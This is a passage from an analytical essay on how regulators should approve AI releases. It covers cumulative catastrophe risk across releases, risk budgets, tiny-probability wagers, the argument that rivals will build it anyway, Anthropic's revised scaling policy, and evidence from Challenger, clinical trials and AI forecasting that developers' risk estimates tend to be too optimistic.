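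In a later post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson explained that this was a tolerance, not a forecast as some readers had thought. His forecast happened to be the same. He thought there was about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, warns against using the Faust parameter to approve individual releases. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6, GPT-7 and every rival's models. Then "after a few dozen releases our species will more likely be extinct than alive".

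His arithmetic is right if the risks are independent. The chance of avoiding catastrophe through n releases, each with risk r, is (1 − r)ⁿ. If r is 2%, that chance falls to 49% at the 35th release. Five developers that each released two models a year would reach that number in three and a half years.

| Risk per release | No catastrophe in 10 releases | In 35 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 49% | 13% |
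| 1% | 90% | 70% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Aaronson gave 2% as the most he would risk to learn the answers to all of humanity's greatest questions. He didn't propose allowing that much risk for each model, and no single model will answer all those questions. An approver who allowed a 2% risk for each of 35 models would be accepting Aaronson's maximum risk 35 times for what might be one set of answers.

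The chance of success shrinks in the same way. Ten independent decisions that each have a 95% chance of going well will all go well about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For a 95% chance that all ten go well, each needs a chance of about 99.5%. Whether that matters depends on what happens when one goes badly. If failures are harmless, the approver should be happy with a 95% chance for each decision, which will usually produce nine or ten successes.

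The blogger Scott Alexander makes this contrast in *Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a reply to Aaronson. If people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, they will probably suffer a few accidents but end up much better off. If each technology would instead destroy the world when it went badly, they would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving all ten.

Alexander compares this to a gambler who starts with $1,000 and wins a double-or-nothing bet 75% of the time. If she bets everything five times in a row, she will have about $7,600 on average, but she has a 76% chance of ending with nothing. The average comes entirely from the 24% of cases in which she wins every bet. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for sizing repeated bets, she should bet half her money each time. Society can recover from leaded petrol or a crashed aeroplane and bet again, but not from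 extinction.

An approver can partly account for this by counting the benefits of all later projects among the losses from a catastrophe. Those benefits are easy to leave out when approvers judge one model at a time.

### When failures share a cause

The risks of different releases are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar training methods, tests and safeguards, so the same mistake may affect many models.

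Suppose there is a 20% chance that the standard method of making models safe has a hidden flaw. If it does, each release has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, there is no risk. The risk of the first release is 0.20 × 10% = 2%, just as before. But the chance of getting through 35 releases is

0.80 + (0.20 × 0.90³⁵) = 80.5%

instead of 49%. Most of the danger is in whether the method is flawed, and people face that danger only once.

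In this case, safe releases are also evidence about later ones. After ten releases without a catastrophe, the chance that the method is flawed falls from 20% to about 8%, and the risk of the next release falls from 2% to 0.8%. If the risks were independent and of a known size, ten safe releases would not change the estimated risk of the eleventh. But an approver should be careful with this reassurance, because if the flaw only matters once models reach a certain level of ability, a long record of safe releases is weak evidence about the first model to reach it.

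Ten decisions that each have a 95% chance of going well have about a 60% chance of all going well if their failures are independent. That chance rises to 95% if a single cause decides all ten, and falls to 50% if no two can fail together. An approver therefore needs some evidence about the causes of failure before using the 60% figure.

A shared cause of failure reduces the total risk when any one failure would kill everyone, but it makes things worse when people could recover from one failure but not from ten. Suppose ten hospitals each use a different diagnostic model, and each model has a 5% chance of failing badly. The expected number of failures is one half, whether or not the failures share a cause. But if they do, all ten models fail together 5% of the time, and patients have no other hospital to go to.

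### Ways to limit the total

An approver could set a lifetime risk budget, which limits the total risk from all future approvals. If the budget is 2% and the approver expects 35 releases with independent risks, each release can carry a risk of about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. Tarsney objects to a "moral risk budget" for individuals because it would forbid one person to take a risk that another may take, just because the first has used up her allowance. Huemer makes the same complaint about juries. One jury might convict at 95% certainty, while another needed 99% because its members had served before.

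These objections are weaker for AI than for juries, because the same people face the risk from every release and have a good reason to care about the total, whereas a defendant has no reason to care what risks a jury imposed on somebody else last year. The harder problem is deciding whether each developer gets its own risk budget or all developers share one. If each of five developers has its own 2% budget, the total risk is almost 10%, and a developer could gain a new allowance by splitting into two companies. If all developers share one budget, each has a reason to use it before the others do, and an excellent project may be proposed after the budget has run out.

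The budget also raises the question of whether to count risks that people have already survived. After ten safe releases, nobody can be harmed by the chance that one of them might have gone wrong, so a developer could reasonably ask the approver to consider only future risks and restart the budget. But if the approver restarted it after every release, the budget would be an ordinary cap of 2% per release.

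The approver could instead judge a whole programme at once, comparing all its expected benefits with its total risk. This fits Aaronson's original figure best, since he was thinking of everything AI might teach people. But nobody can describe the 35th model in a programme well enough to estimate its risk. A programme also has no natural boundaries, so a developer can choose what to include to suit itself. Suppose that nine releases are each worth 20 points and a tenth is worth −50. The programme is worth 130 points and passes, although dropping the tenth release would raise its value to 180, so the approver still has to judge each release separately. If the approver applies an ordinary cut-off to the whole programme, Huemer's objection about the courts also applies again, because the total risk of a long enough series of good decisions will exceed the cut-off.

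If the cut-off tightens with each release, no one has to predict how many releases there will be. If the cap is 1% for the first release, 0.5% for the second, and half the previous cap for each one after that, the total can never exceed 2%. But the tenth release would have to show a risk below 1 in 50,000, which no current test could establish. Huemer points out that courts following such a rule would soon need absolute certainty to convict anyone. The rule also allows the most risk to whoever comes first, for no reason except timing.

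The best compromise is probably a budget for the risk of catastrophe that covers every developer for a fixed period. Each release would also have to be worthwhile by itself. A limit of 0.1% a year would add up to about 3.4% over 35 years. Renewing the budget lets the total risk grow, but slowly enough for people to reconsider it, and a good project that doesn't fit within one year's budget can apply again the next year. Having many decisions calls for a stricter limit on the risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't require a higher success threshold.

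### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Expected value's weakness with large promised benefits is worst when a project has almost no chance of success. Suppose a developer says its model has a one in a million chance of producing a benefit worth 10 million points. If the project costs 5 points and carries no other risk, its expected value is 10 − 5 = 5 points, so it passes the break-even test. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger persuades someone to hand over their wallet by promising an astronomical reward.

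An obvious defence is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas) discusses a version called Nicolausian discounting, which Smith and Monton have defended. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) notes that ignoring improbable outcomes would solve several difficult problems at once. It would also help absolutists, because a court that could ignore a sufficiently small chance of innocence could convict people without breaking an absolute rule.

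Ignoring small chances also leads to strange choices. Imagine someone who is certain to receive a year of happy life. She can repeatedly make a swap that multiplies the number of happy years by ten but leaves her with 99.9% of her previous chance of getting them. Each swap seems worth making. After 10,000 swaps, she has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of an unimaginably long life, and will almost certainly get nothing. To avoid this, she has to refuse a swap at some point, even though it would offer ten times as many years for a tiny reduction in her chance of getting them. Beckstead and Thomas call theories "reckless" if they imply she should keep swapping and "timid" if they imply she should stop, and argue that both kinds have serious problems.

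Barrington also objects that the result depends on how people divide up the possibilities. A 1 in 1,000 chance that someone will use a model to make a weapon may be too large to ignore. But a developer could list 1,000 equally likely ways of making the weapon, each with a one in a million chance, and ignore them all. Small risks add up over many decisions, too. An approver who ignored a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe in each of 10,000 decisions would face a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

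Häggström thinks nobody should worry about a 10⁻³⁰ chance that a model will end civilisation, since even crossing a street probably has a greater chance of doing so. A one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people is equivalent, in expectation, to 8,000 deaths. He would give that figure serious weight, but doesn't think it settles the matter, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. His objection to current AI development doesn't depend on that dispute, because he puts its risk at 10 per cent or more.

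The case for ignoring tiny probabilities concerns chances like one in a million, so it does not support a success threshold well above zero. An approver could use it to reject a project that offered a minute chance of an enormous benefit, but would need another argument to reject one with a 5% or 20% chance of success.

Repeated decisions strengthen the case for long shots that can only fail harmlessly. Suppose that forty developers each propose a safe project with a 10% chance of success, and that a success is worth 100 points and each project uses resources worth 5. Each project has an expected net value of 5 points. If their chances are independent, four will succeed on average, and there is a 98.5% chance that at least one will. A rule requiring at least a 50% chance of success would reject all forty.

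## Judging the argument that rivals will build it anyway

A developer can admit that its project is dangerous and still ask for approval, because rejecting the project might not make anyone safer. If a less careful rival is about to build the same system, people face the danger either way. Similarly, just war theorists have long allowed countries under attack to fight against odds that would rule out other wars.

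### Wars of choice and wars of defence

Francisco Suárez, one of the Spanish thinkers who introduced the success condition, distinguished defensive war from aggressive war. By aggressive war he meant a war that a ruler starts to punish or put right a serious wrong when the offender refuses to make amends, not a war of conquest. Macedo (2012) explains in *The Law of War in Francisco Suárez* that such a ruler acts rather like a judge, since no court has authority over both sovereigns. Even with a just cause, the ruler does wrong by fighting if he ignores the damage that war could do to his own state, because he fails in the justice he owes his people.

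The essay in Public Discourse wrongly attributes the standard of moral certainty of victory to Suárez. It came from an earlier theologian, Cajetan, and Suárez thought it too strict. Macedo reports that Suárez objected that rulers can rarely be certain of winning, that waiting for certainty may harm the state, and that a weak ruler could never go to war with a strong one. Suárez asked for at least an even chance, judged in light of how badly the state needed the war. With worse odds, he thought a ruler should almost always avoid an aggressive war but should still attempt a defensive one, because a defensive war is fought from necessity rather than choice.

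Suárez therefore required something close to a 50% chance of success, but only for wars of choice. He also thought anyone could fight in self-defence without a sovereign's authority. If a developer in a race counted as a defender, it might not need good odds or anyone's permission.

Belgium in 1914 shows why people accept the exception. Germany demanded free passage for its army, and the Belgian chief of staff told the king's council that Belgium could not stop the Germans alone. Belgium fought anyway. According to McInerney, its resistance delayed the Germans by only two days, and there were an estimated 30,000 casualties during the war. Most commentators still think Belgium was entitled to resist.

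McInerney agrees, but he counts the deterrence of future invasions as a success instead of making an exception. This does little to support a developer's argument, because resistance makes the next invasion less attractive, whereas a company that speeds up its work gives its rivals a reason to speed up too.

### Supreme emergency

A developer might also cite Michael Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency as an excuse. Walzer took the phrase from Winston Churchill, who used it for the Nazi threat to Britain. His exemption mainly concerns conduct during a war, and it allows a state to break even the rule against attacking civilians. The danger must be imminent and much worse than an ordinary defeat. Occupation or the loss of territory is not enough, but the murder or exile of a large part of the population could be.

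Walzer thinks leaders who order such attacks are justified but still have "dirty hands". Brian Orend thinks extreme duress can only excuse them. An approver should care about the difference because an excuse reduces blame after someone has done wrong, but is not a reason to give permission in advance.

A rival's AI could be dangerous enough to meet Walzer's second condition if it might kill everyone or give a dictatorship permanent control, but losing customers to a competitor could not meet that condition. The developer would also need evidence that the rival was close to finishing its AI.

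Even then, the comparison with a defender has serious problems. If building something dangerous makes the rival an aggressor, it makes the developer one too. Macedo notes that Suárez rejected ambition and greed as causes for war because any state could invoke them, which would make the same war just on both sides. The argument about rivals has the same flaw, because any two competitors can invoke each other to justify going ahead.

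A developer also lacks the consent that Belgium's government had, since Belgians broadly supported the decision to fight.

The most important difference is that a country's army can stop or at least slow an invader, whereas building a second dangerous AI system doesn't reduce the danger from the first unless it causes the rival to give up or take more care.

### The premise that carries the argument

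The rivalry argument has four premises:

1. If we hold back, a rival will probably build a similar system.
2. The rival's system would be more dangerous than ours.
3. If we go ahead, the rival will not build its system.
4. Nothing less dangerous would stop the rival.

Developers usually defend the first two, but the argument depends on the third. Suppose a developer's project has a 10% risk of catastrophe and a rival's has a 15% risk. If the developer holds back, there is a 90% chance the rival will proceed. If both proceed, assume their risks are independent.

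| Decision | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.90 × 15% | 13.5% |
| Proceed, and the rival gives up | 10% | 10% |
| Proceed, and the rival is unaffected | 1 − (0.90 × 0.865) | 22% |

(The 0.865 is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from the rival, after allowing for the 10% chance that it never proceeds.)

The first two premises are true in every row. Proceeding lowers the total risk by 3.5 percentage points if the developer displaces its rival, but raises it by almost nine points if it doesn't, because people then face two dangerous systems. The increase is the project's marginal risk, the amount it adds to the danger from everyone else.

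The developer will not know in advance whether the rival will give up. If d is the chance that it does, proceeding lowers the total risk only if

10% + (1 − d) × 12.15% < 13.5%

where 12.15% is the extra risk when the rival is unaffected. The condition holds if d is above about 71%. A developer that merely thinks displacement is more likely than not has therefore failed to make its case, even if it is right about everything else.

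The argument also depends on how likely the rival is to proceed. If that chance were only 60%, holding back would leave a risk of 9%. Building would carry the developer's own 10% risk, which is worse, even if it were certain to displace the rival's project. The two risks would be equal if the rival had a 67% chance of proceeding.

A second system could add less risk if it shares flaws with the first. Suppose the rival's system would fail in every case in which the developer's would, and in some others. The total risk if both proceed is then 14.5% instead of 22%. That is still slightly higher than the 13.5% risk without the developer's project, so the overlap makes an unnecessary project less harmful but not beneficial.

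A developer might answer that it can make its rival safer without stopping it, for example by sharing safety research. This is possible, but the effect would have to be large. If the rival were still as likely to proceed, its risk would have to fall from 15% to about 4% to offset the developer's own 10%. Competition could also make the rival less safe. If the rival cut corners to keep up and its risk rose to 25%, the total risk would be 30%.

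### Evidence that a rival will give up

The best evidence that a project would displace a rival's would be a firm agreement by the rival to stop. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing and assist a safer project was roughly this kind of agreement, which is one reason its loose wording matters. Without such an agreement, a developer could point to customers or investors it expects to take from the rival. But a successful launch can also persuade investors to put more money into the whole field.

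There may be many rivals. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 artificial general intelligence projects in 37 countries. Some of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. With two rivals like the one in the example, the total risk is 25% if the project holds back. Going ahead lowers the risk only to 22% if it displaces one rival, and raises it to 33% if it displaces neither.

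An approver should also ask whether it can stop the rival. A company may have to treat its competitor's plans as fixed, but a government that licenses both companies does not. If each company argues that the other will build the project anyway, the government can refuse both, which reduces the risk to zero in the two-company example. The argument is stronger when the rival is abroad, where the government may not be able to stop it.

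Even if a project were certain to displace a rival's, that might not justify it morally, because of the extra weight Hurka gives to harm a state causes directly. If a developer must count harm from its own system at more than 1.35 times the harm from a rival's, its 10% risk is worse than the 13.5% risk it would prevent. A government responsible for everyone at risk has less reason to apply that extra weight, since a disaster would kill its citizens whichever company caused it. It could reasonably approve a safer project to prevent a more dangerous one, but only if the safer project would actually do so.

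### When pausing is rational

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In an early model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, competing teams neglect safety to win, and knowing more about each other's progress can make this worse. Later writers have disagreed about what kind of game the race is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather pause if it could be sure the other would too.

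*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) shows that either description can be right, depending on how bad the two sides think a catastrophe would be. In its model, two states each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A safe win is worth 1 point. In the harshest version, losing safely is worth nothing, and both states lose C points in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

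Racing improves a state's chance of winning. For two equally capable states, with the lowest level of uncertainty that the paper illustrates, racing against a state that pauses raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. If the other state is pausing, a state does better to pause as well when

0.50 > 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

The left side is its expected score if it pauses, and the right side is its expected score if it races. Pausing is better when C is above about 1.6, meaning that a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good.

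Pausing alone is much harder to justify. A state that pauses while an equally matched rival races has only an 18% chance of winning and still faces most of the danger. It should pause alone only if C is above about 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, it is stable for both states to pause or for both to race, meaning that neither would gain by changing its choice alone. Both states would prefer that they both pause, but each is afraid of pausing while the other races.

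The thresholds change with the assumptions. The table gives them for equally capable states, using the formulas and settings in the paper.

| Version of the model | Both pausing is stable if C is above | Pausing alone is rational if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller advantage for the winner, low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

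Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because rushing is less likely to decide who wins. Losing is also less frightening when the winner gains a smaller advantage.

When one state is well ahead, the two may choose differently. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice. In the harshest version, the leader should pause whatever its rival does if C is above about 1.4, but the rival should still race against a pausing leader until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the rival tries to overtake it, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". The leader would still have a 62% chance of winning, and the total risk of catastrophe would be about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

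These results refute the claim that racing is always in a state's interest, but some of the model's assumptions favor pausing and others favor racing. A state that pauses can still build superintelligence, and without any risk, which makes pausing look better than it would be in practice. Pausing in the model is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban. The model also ends the race as soon as one state wins, so the winner always displaces its rival, though Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a loser might carry on and build its own system. The model thus assumes that the third premise of the rivalry argument is true, and pausing can still be rational.

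C is also hard to choose. Many people would say that human extinction is far more than nine times as bad as losing a race, in which case a state should pause even if its rival doesn't. But the model depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried, citing the safety institutes they have set up since 2023 and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, but they accept that competition still dominates. The model also counts only what the two states care about. People elsewhere would suffer the catastrophe without winning the race, so an approver who counted them would have a stronger reason to favour a pause.

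### The case for racing to gain time

The best argument for racing works even if the rival does not give up immediately. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should build a large lead in AI and then use part of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A country that is a year ahead can spend six months making its system safer and still finish first. It can also negotiate an international safety regime from a strong position. A careful country that stops early loses both opportunities. Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never lose power.

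A permanent ban may not be possible either. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, accept that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. If somebody will eventually build it, there is some reason to want a careful country to have it first.

In the earlier example, if a lead gave the developer time for safety work that halved its own risk from 10% to 5%, it would need only a 34% chance of displacing its rival instead of 71%. It would still need some chance of doing so, because with no displacement the total risk would be about 18%.

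Rendall and colleagues raise several problems with Aschenbrenner's plan. An American monopoly could help a dictator at home. China might start a war rather than allow the United States to gain a decisive advantage, though they see reasons to doubt that it would. The plan also assumes that the US government would want a safety regime, but the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

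China may not be racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the story of a Chinese race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also point out that the United States has allowed sales of powerful Nvidia chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. But in September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan does not show that its government is racing, but it makes it harder to assume that China would stop if America did. An American programme to win the race could also persuade China to join it.

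A lead is useful for safety only if the leader slows down. A government that won't slow down when it is six months ahead, for fear that its rival will catch up, can give the same reason when it is a year ahead. An approver who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument should therefore ask the developer to commit in advance to how much of the lead it will give up, and under what conditions.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

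Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic published a new version that dropped this commitment.

Anthropic described a collective-action problem, in which everyone would benefit if all the parties acted together but none can achieve much alone. It argued that if only the careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The careful developers would also lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models, and the world could end up less safe.

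Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had earlier promoted commitments of this kind, defended the change. He thought that a promise to pause regardless of what competitors did no longer suited the situation. He also worried that rigid rules would distort judgement, because staff will be under pressure to conclude that the safeguards are good enough if the only alternative is to stop the whole company. He thought companies should be able to admit that a commitment was a mistake.

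Critics replied that competition was easy to foresee in 2023, and that a promise to pause has little value if the developer drops it when pausing would hurt the developer. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, warned that without clear points at which a developer must stop, the risk could rise gradually without any single moment causing alarm.

Karnofsky is right that people can distort the evidence when a rule is burdensome to follow. That is a good reason to have someone else judge the evidence, but a weaker reason to drop the rule. Anthropic's collective-action argument is also incomplete. It shows that a pause by one company would leave most of the danger in place, as the 13.5% in the example does, but not that continuing would reduce the total danger. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has withdrawn after years of competition, so Anthropic's case depends mostly on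 its influence over how safely others work. That influence may be real, since companies can copy each other's safety methods, but the example suggests how large it would have to be for continuing to reduce the total danger.

Anthropic's one remaining commitment to delay applies if it has a clear lead over its competitors. It will then hold back development or release until it can show that it has the risk of catastrophe under control. The race models give some support to this condition, because a leader loses less by pausing than a company that is level with its rivals. The condition also addresses Aschenbrenner's critics by specifying when the leader would use its lead to delay.

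Its weakness is that Anthropic itself must judge whether it has a clear lead, and the pressure Karnofsky described applies to that judgement too. A company that doesn't want to stop can find a test on which a rival is close behind. An outside body could make the decision more credible by measuring the lead with tests chosen in advance, if rivals gave it access to their unreleased models.

Anthropic's commitment and OpenAI's old promise would fit together well. If Anthropic were far ahead and close to building artificial general intelligence, it would slow down to make its system safe. OpenAI, if it accepted that Anthropic was careful enough, would stop competing and help. But in a close race, neither company would have to do anything. An agreement to pause together would be more useful in that case, because each company could stop without falling behind the other. Each would need a way to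 check that the other had stopped, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that states, at least, would readily accept the monitoring this requires.

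## Testing the developer's estimate

The break-even formula, the risk cap and the argument about rivals all require probabilities, and an approver will usually get them from the developer. Suppose the developer of the medicine model estimates that it has an 80% chance of success and a 1% risk of catastrophe. No one knows the model better than the developer, but the developer also wants approval and has never seen the kind of catastrophe whose probability it is estimating.

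### What a developer knows and what it has to guess

A developer knows what data it used, how the model scored on each test, which safeguards failed in the laboratory and what its staff changed as a result. This is the best evidence available, and an approver should use it. The developer is less reliable when it turns test results into a probability, because its staff probably believe in the project and the company may need the revenue.

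The developer also gets very little feedback on its estimates. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict. A weather forecaster can check within a few months whether it rains on about 80% of the days for which she predicts an 80% chance. A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% per release has no such check. After 35 releases without a catastrophe, the risk could be zero, 1% or 5%. Even if it were 8%, the developer would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 35 safely. To show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 safe releases.

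Spaceflight and medicine do have records of what happened next, so researchers can compare the estimates of people running a project with the results.

### The estimates before Challenger

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers at NASA expected to lose a shuttle about once in 100 flights, while managers put the figure at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

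He also collected estimates of the chance that the shuttle's main engines would make a mission fail:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The engineers who made the engines were more than 30 times as optimistic as the engineers at Marshall. An approver who asks a developer's technical staff instead of its executives will probably get a better estimate of the risk, but it may still be far too low.

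NASA could have used a record of comparable cases. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more realistic for mature designs, and that great care might bring the figure below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the probability of success for a manned vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be.

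The officials also misread their own warnings. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. The deepest erosion was a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the seals to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. Such a bridge has no safety factor, because it was designed not to crack at all. He suggested that managers either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to protect NASA's funding or sincerely believed their figure because they barely communicated with their engineers. An AI developer's estimate could be too optimistic for either reason.

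Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was about 1 in 4,000 if the managers were right and 22% if the engineers were. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure, and had given the engineers' figure the remaining 1%, should have been about 90% sure of the engineers' figure after the accident.

The engineers were too optimistic as well. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used what NASA had learned in 30 years of flights to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. The risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the recalculated risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. At that level, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was only about 12%, so NASA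 had been lucky, and its managers took its safe flights as evidence that the risk was low.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett also estimated how much danger a careful analyst would have missed by counting only the causes of failure that people understood at the time. They did the same for other technologies.

| Technology | Early risk, as a multiple of the risk from known causes |
|---|---|
| Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 |
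| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 |
| Space shuttle, just before the Challenger accident | About 5 |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 |
| Delta rocket | About 1 |

The Soviet engineers worked under extreme time pressure and the Atlas engineers under somewhat less. Delta's designers started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The reactor figure compares a well-known safety study's prediction of one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation with the three core melts that occurred in about 15,000 years.

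Frontier AI has more in common with the early Soviet rockets than with the Delta rocket, because developers are in a hurry and the most dangerous abilities are new. If the developer of the medicine model has counted only the dangers it understands, an approver might multiply its 1% risk estimate by five or ten. With the values used earlier for success, catastrophe and cost, the project is worthwhile if the risk is below 7.5%, so it would pass at 5% and fail at 10%. A 1% cap would exclude it in either case. Nobody knows whether multipliers from rockets and reactors apply to AI, but an approver who makes no adjustment is using a multiplier of one, which fits only the Delta rocket.

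### Doctors forecasting their own trials

Clinical trials provide a much larger sample. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* (2022), Daniel Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the lead investigators of 4,443 newly registered trials how likely their trial was to find a statistically significant benefit on its main measure, recruit as many patients as planned, and finish on time. (The shuttle analyst was Allan Benjamin.) Investigators from 740 trials replied, and the researchers then waited for the results.

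| Outcome | Trials with results | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Finished on time | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25. The investigators matched that score when predicting whether their treatments would work, and did much worse when predicting recruitment and timing.

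People tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. They picture the steps in their plan but not the possible delays. The usual remedy is to set the plan aside and ask how similar projects have gone. In a sample of more than 7,000 trials, 27% had finished on time. A forecaster who knew only that figure and gave every trial in the study a 27% chance of finishing on time would have scored 0.14 on timing, compared with 0.52 for the investigators.

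The investigators did know something useful about their treatments. In pairs of trials where one found a benefit and the other didn't, the investigator of the successful trial had given the higher forecast about 76% of the time. An approver can therefore trust a developer's ranking of its own projects more than its numerical estimates. For example, if comparable projects succeed 40% of the time and the developer estimates 80%, the approver might start at 40% and move part of the way towards 80%, going further if the developer's past forecasts have been accurate.

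Benjamin, Hey and colleagues warn against reading too much into their results. Only 17% of the investigators replied, nobody paid them to be accurate, and some may have felt they should sound confident. A developer asking for approval has an even stronger reason to sound confident, so that last possibility doesn't make its estimate more trustworthy.

Experts without a direct stake may not do much better. In an earlier study, *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (2020), cancer specialists showed little skill in predicting whether trials would succeed. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues also describe a study in which neurologists working on a trial were no more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts. If that is common, much of the optimism comes from a shared professional outlook, and asking independent experts from the same field will not remove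 it.

Specialist knowledge also did not help in another test. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared researchers' forecasts with the results of five attempts to repeat published laboratory studies, none of which reproduced the original result. When the researchers took a side on whether a repeat would reach statistical significance, they were right only 20% of the time, and those with expertise in the specific area were right 13% of the time. But the test was small, and because all five attempts turned out the same way, someone who always predicted failure would have been right every time.

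### How AI forecasts have fared

AI forecasters have lately made the opposite mistake, expecting too little progress, though their earlier record was better. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* revisited a survey in which 352 AI researchers had predicted the dates of 32 milestones, and judged six years later that the predictions had been about right overall. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the best model's score on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The largest miss was on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

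The errors grew in 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own.

| Forecast for the end of 2026 | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 32% on FrontierMath | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI can do tasks that take people 3 hours, with 80% reliability | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
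| $90 billion combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd says that when a leader predicted something within six months, it usually took six to eighteen months. The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

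These results may be weaker evidence about forecasters than the number of misses suggests. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so several of his forecasts were too low. If other forecasters did the same, a single wrong assumption could explain many of their misses. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic output by now. Todd also judges company leaders by a rule of thumb, without a full list of their predictions.

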